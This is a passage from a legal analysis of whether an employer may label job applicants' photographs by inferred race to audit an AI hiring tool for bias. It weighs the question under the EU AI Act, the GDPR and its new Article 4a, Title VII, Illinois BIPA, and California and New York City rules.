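The ban does not cover the "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets". In an example close to the employer's case, the Commission's guidelines state that a developer may label biometric data to prevent an algorithm from inviting fewer members of an ethnic group to interviews because that group did worse in its training data. According to the guidelines, the AI Act may require such labelling for high-risk systems, which must meet extra standards.

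The example concerns training data, while the employer wants to test a finished tool on real applicants. The exception probably covers both, since it would be strange to permit labels for preventing a bias but not for checking whether the prevention worked. The guidelines also cite a recital of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, that mentions only sorting images by hair or eye colour. Limiting the exception to such traits would exclude race, but it would also leave the exception with almost no effect, because Article 5(1)(g) never banned sorting by hair colour.

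Reading the exception very broadly also causes problems, because any collection of photographs is a dataset and an advertiser could call its targeting "labelling". The guidelines treat sorting social media users by assumed sexual orientation to show them advertisements as prohibited. The difference between the advertiser and the employer seems to be that the advertiser acts on each person's label. The employer would have a much weaker claim to the exception if its recruiters could see the race labels.

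The dataset must also be lawfully acquired, including under the GDPR. Even if the exception applies, the guidelines classify systems intended for biometric categorisation by sensitive attributes as high-risk. The employer could therefore have two high-risk systems, the hiring tool and the labeller.

### Inferred data under the GDPR

Article 9(1) of the GDPR, quoted by the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Schrems v Meta* (2024), prohibits processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin" unless an exception applies. It also covers biometric data, but only when the purpose is to identify a particular person. An employer that only wants to sort its applicants already knows who they are, so the rule on racial or ethnic origin is the one that applies.

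Two judgments established that the rule can apply to data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. The CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names, which can reveal sexual orientation. *A view from Brussels*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes the court's conclusion that Article 9 covers facts revealed by "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

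In the second case, the CJEU (2023) considered Meta's collection of data on its users' visits to other websites and its linking of that data to their accounts. The court ruled that where the visits relate to a sensitive category, this counts as processing sensitive data if it can reveal such information.

The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, concludes that data is sensitive if a protected characteristic could be inferred from it. On that view, an applicant's photograph or surname might be sensitive before anyone had labelled it, and IAPP questions how far this reasoning extends. Whatever the answer, once the employer attaches the label "Black" to a named applicant, it holds a record of that person's apparent race. Arguing that the labeller is often wrong would not be a safe defence, because the employer would still be recording the label as the applicant's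 race.

The employer therefore needs an exception under Article 9(2) as well as an ordinary legal basis under Article 6. The EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, confirms this double requirement for a different activity, collecting training data, in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). A common basis under Article 6 is "legitimate interest", which requires that the aim is legitimate, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the applicants' rights do not outweigh it.

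Explicit consent is one possible exception under Article 9(2), but applicants may not feel free to refuse someone who is deciding whether to hire them. An employer that contacts every applicant for permission to infer their race could instead ask them their race directly.

### Article 4a

Another exception is Article 4a of the AI Act, added by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The article lets organisations "exceptionally process" sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The previous rule covered only providers of high-risk systems, broadly the companies that develop them. Article 4a also covers organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models.

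The employer in this example bought its hiring tool, so it comes under the second paragraph of Article 4a. The processing must be strictly necessary to find or correct a bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A racial gap in interview invitations would qualify as such a bias. The paragraph permits this processing but does not require it.

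All six of the following conditions apply as well. The right-hand column is an interpretation of what they would mean for the employer.

| Condition in Article 4a | Consequence for the employer |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively | It has to explain why invented applications with different photographs would not reveal the bias |
| Technical limits on re-use, strong security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | It stores the labels under codes instead of names, where the hiring tool cannot use them |
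| Strict, documented access controls and confidentiality duties | A few named auditors see the labels, and recruiters do not |
| No transmission to other parties or access by them | It runs the labeller on its own computers |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | It cannot keep the labels indefinitely for later audits |
| Records of why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not suffice | It writes down its reasons, including what else it considered |

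The fourth condition could rule out the most convenient labellers. If the employer uses a commercial model to label photographs by race, the model's developer has handled the labels too. The employer might argue that a contractor acting on its instructions is not another party, but it can avoid the question by running an open model on its own hardware. Airbnb's arrangement, in which an outside partner assigns perceived race, would raise the same problem.

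The synthetic-data condition is easier to meet. Invented applications can show whether changing only the face changes the tool's output, but not how the tool treats real applicants, whose schools, addresses and work histories also differ between groups.

The data protection authorities influenced the amendment's wording. The Commission's original proposal required the processing only to be "necessary", or "necessary and proportionate" for the newly included organisations. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), issued in January, the EDPB and the EDPS (which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions) supported the extension in principle but asked lawmakers to restore strict necessity and to limit the new permission to sufficiently serious risks. The final amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires strict necessity throughout.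 The EDPB and EDPS also asked for examples outside the high-risk category, and the regulation's preamble mentions tools that assess applications for public permits.

### Whether the permission covers creating the data

Article 4a lets the employer "process" sensitive data. The employer has none yet and would have to infer it, but the article does not mention inference.

The best argument that the permission covers inferring a person's race is that "processing" should have the same meaning whether the law permits it or forbids it. The GDPR defines processing very broadly, and the Court of Justice has applied the ban on processing sensitive data to information that someone could deduce. The Commission's guidelines also describe using biometric categorisation systems to label data so that it represents all groups equally, which means inferring the labels. A permission limited to recorded race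 would be useless to most organisations, because they haven't recorded it.

On the other side, the EDPB and EDPS insist that exceptions to the ban on processing sensitive data should be narrowly defined. The conditions in Article 4a cover storing, sharing and deleting data, but none requires the data to be accurate, which would be surprising if lawmakers had inferred labels in mind. Inference can also be more intrusive than using an existing record, because it assigns a race to people who chose not to state one. The Commission's guidelines also carry limited weight here, because they were published 17 months before Article 4a entered into force and interpret the AI Act's ban, not the GDPR's.

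The consistency argument seems stronger, but winning it might not help the employer much. The employer would still struggle to show strict necessity if it could ask applicants for their race, since a self-reported sample might be enough to measure the gap. An inaccurate labeller would weaken the case further. Several of the models that Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested recognised almost no Latino faces, and it is hard to argue that labels are necessary for a measurement if they are too inaccurate to support it. The employer would have the best case if it had tried a voluntary survey, received too few answers, and checked the labeller on a small sample from every group.

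In June 2026, Roccia reported in *A view from Brussels* that the Commission and the EDPB were preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together, including for bias detection, and that a final version could follow by the end of the year. The guidelines may settle some of this. Until then, the EDPB and EDPS hold that all the GDPR's conditions apply to anyone relying on Article 4a, with data protection authorities as the main supervisors.

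The employer avoids most of these problems with gender and age, because neither is a special category under the GDPR. The employer needs an ordinary legal basis but no exception under Article 9.

### United States discrimination law

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5(1)(g). The main federal law on the employer's test is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating applicants differently because of their race. It also prohibits disparate impact, which means using a practice that disadvantages a group, even unintentionally, unless the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The evidence is usually statistical, and federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat failing the 80% rule as a sign of disparate impact.

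Title VII does not forbid employers from finding out or estimating applicants' race for such a comparison. Federal instructions for workforce reports have long let employers record an employee's race by observation if the employee declines to state it. But race labels that reached recruiters could become evidence of disparate treatment. Title VII prohibits adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race. An employer may therefore use the labels to find a gap, but it can't close the gap by adding points to the scores of applicants labelled Black.

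Federal enforcement policy has moved away from statistical evidence of discrimination. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, including under Title VII. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue. The order weakens one reason to run the test by making a federal investigation less likely, but the results could still help an applicant's lawyer.

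Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in recruitment in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally. Under California regulations from October 2025, evidence that an employer tested its system for bias, or failed to, can count in a discrimination case.

### State privacy laws and inferred race

Illinois also has the best-known biometric privacy law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a company to get a person's written release before collecting a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, so labelling 2,000 applicants' photographs without releases could cost a company $2 million to $10 million.

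The law excludes photographs and demographic data from its definition of a biometric identifier. A race label is therefore not an identifier in itself, and the dispute would be about how the model produced it. Some courts have allowed claims over face scans made from photographs. But Facebook computed numbers called "face signatures" from faces in uploaded pictures, and in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024) a federal appeals court ruled that these fell outside the law because they could not identify anyone. The employer could argue that CLIP's embeddings cannot identify anyone either. That defence would be weaker if an applicant showed that the embeddings could match two photographs of the same person.

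California regulates the inference more directly. Its consumer privacy law covers job applicants, and its definition of personal information includes inferences used to build a profile of someone. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this includes inferences a business generates itself. Applicants could therefore ask to see the race the employer had assigned them. Colorado's privacy rules generally require consent for inferences about race, but the state's privacy law mostly excludes job applicants.

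New York City's law addresses the employer's plan most specifically. Employers there may use automated hiring tools only after an independent bias audit that compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The agency that enforces the law has told employers that the audit may not use inferred or imputed demographic data. The employer could still label photographs for internal checks, but the required audit would need applicants' own answers about their sex and race or ethnicity, or suitable test data.
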